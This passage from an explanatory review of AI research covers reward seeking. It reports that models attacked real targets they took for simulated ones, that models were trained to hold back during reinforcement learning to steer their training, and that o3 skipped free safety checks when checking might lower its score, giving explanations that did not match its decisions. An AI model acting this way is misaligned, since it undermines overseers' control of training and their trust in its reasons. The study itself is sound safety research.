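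Neither model tampered with its reward, and the link between their behavior and reward is weaker than in Howe and Carroll's experiment. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but this reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

The incidents also show how easily people can misread a model's beliefs. Anthropic first reported that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. Its tools for reading internal activity gave only weak evidence of what the models believed. One of these tools, which translates internal activity into sentences, indicated that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where Claude Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly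 called it simulated. The tool can produce false statements, so Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive.

### Going without and declining to look

None of these studies reports a language model that rationed its own reward to collect more later. The self-grading experiment would not have encouraged this, because a high grade was worth the same however long the model had gone without one. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back during reinforcement learning so that they would resist gaining certain abilities. Those models limited themselves to control the outcome of training rather than to save up reward.

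There is more evidence on whether models avoid information. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gave four models the role of a professional about to launch a system. They could check for safety problems first or launch at once. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and stopping earned 0. Checking reduced the score by up to 60 points.

If every problem would cause a failure and a check would always find it, these are the average scores:

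| Chance of a problem | Launch without checking | Check for free | Check at a cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 90 | 30 |
| 40% | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 70% | −75 | 30 | −30 |

A model that only maximized points would always accept a free check, in line with Good's result that free information cannot lower expected utility. It would give up 60 points for a check only if the chance of a problem was above 40 per cent. Skipping a check with a large points penalty is therefore sometimes sensible, and does not necessarily show that the model is trying to stay ignorant.

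The models checked less when checking cost more, but the likelihood of a problem had surprisingly little effect. Raising it from 10 to 70 per cent increased checking by at most 21 percentage points. The severity of the problem mattered much more. OpenAI's o3 checked 15 per cent of the time when the problem would be negligible and 89 per cent when it would be severe. Overall, o3 checked in 48 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 96 per cent.

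A classifier found no case in which a model said it skipped the check because it did not want to know. This is weak evidence about the models' motives, because Tafveez also found that their explanations often did not match what changed their decisions. For instance, they frequently cited the probability of a problem, although it had little effect on their decisions.

In 50 scenarios, all four models always checked when checking was free and created no duties. Tafveez then added a duty to fix whatever the check found, which could delay or cancel the launch. Two models still always checked, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 per cent of the time and o3 only 40 per cent. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3's rate rose to 86 per cent.

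o3 turned down free information mainly when having it might lower its score. In this it was more like the union leader who would rather not know what the members would accept than the people who avoid a medical test because they dread the result. Nothing in the experiment suggests that o3 was protecting a comforting belief. The points existed only in the scenario's text and were never used as training reward, so the result shows that o3 avoided information to pursue a stated goal. It leaves open whether a model would do the same to protect its actual reward.
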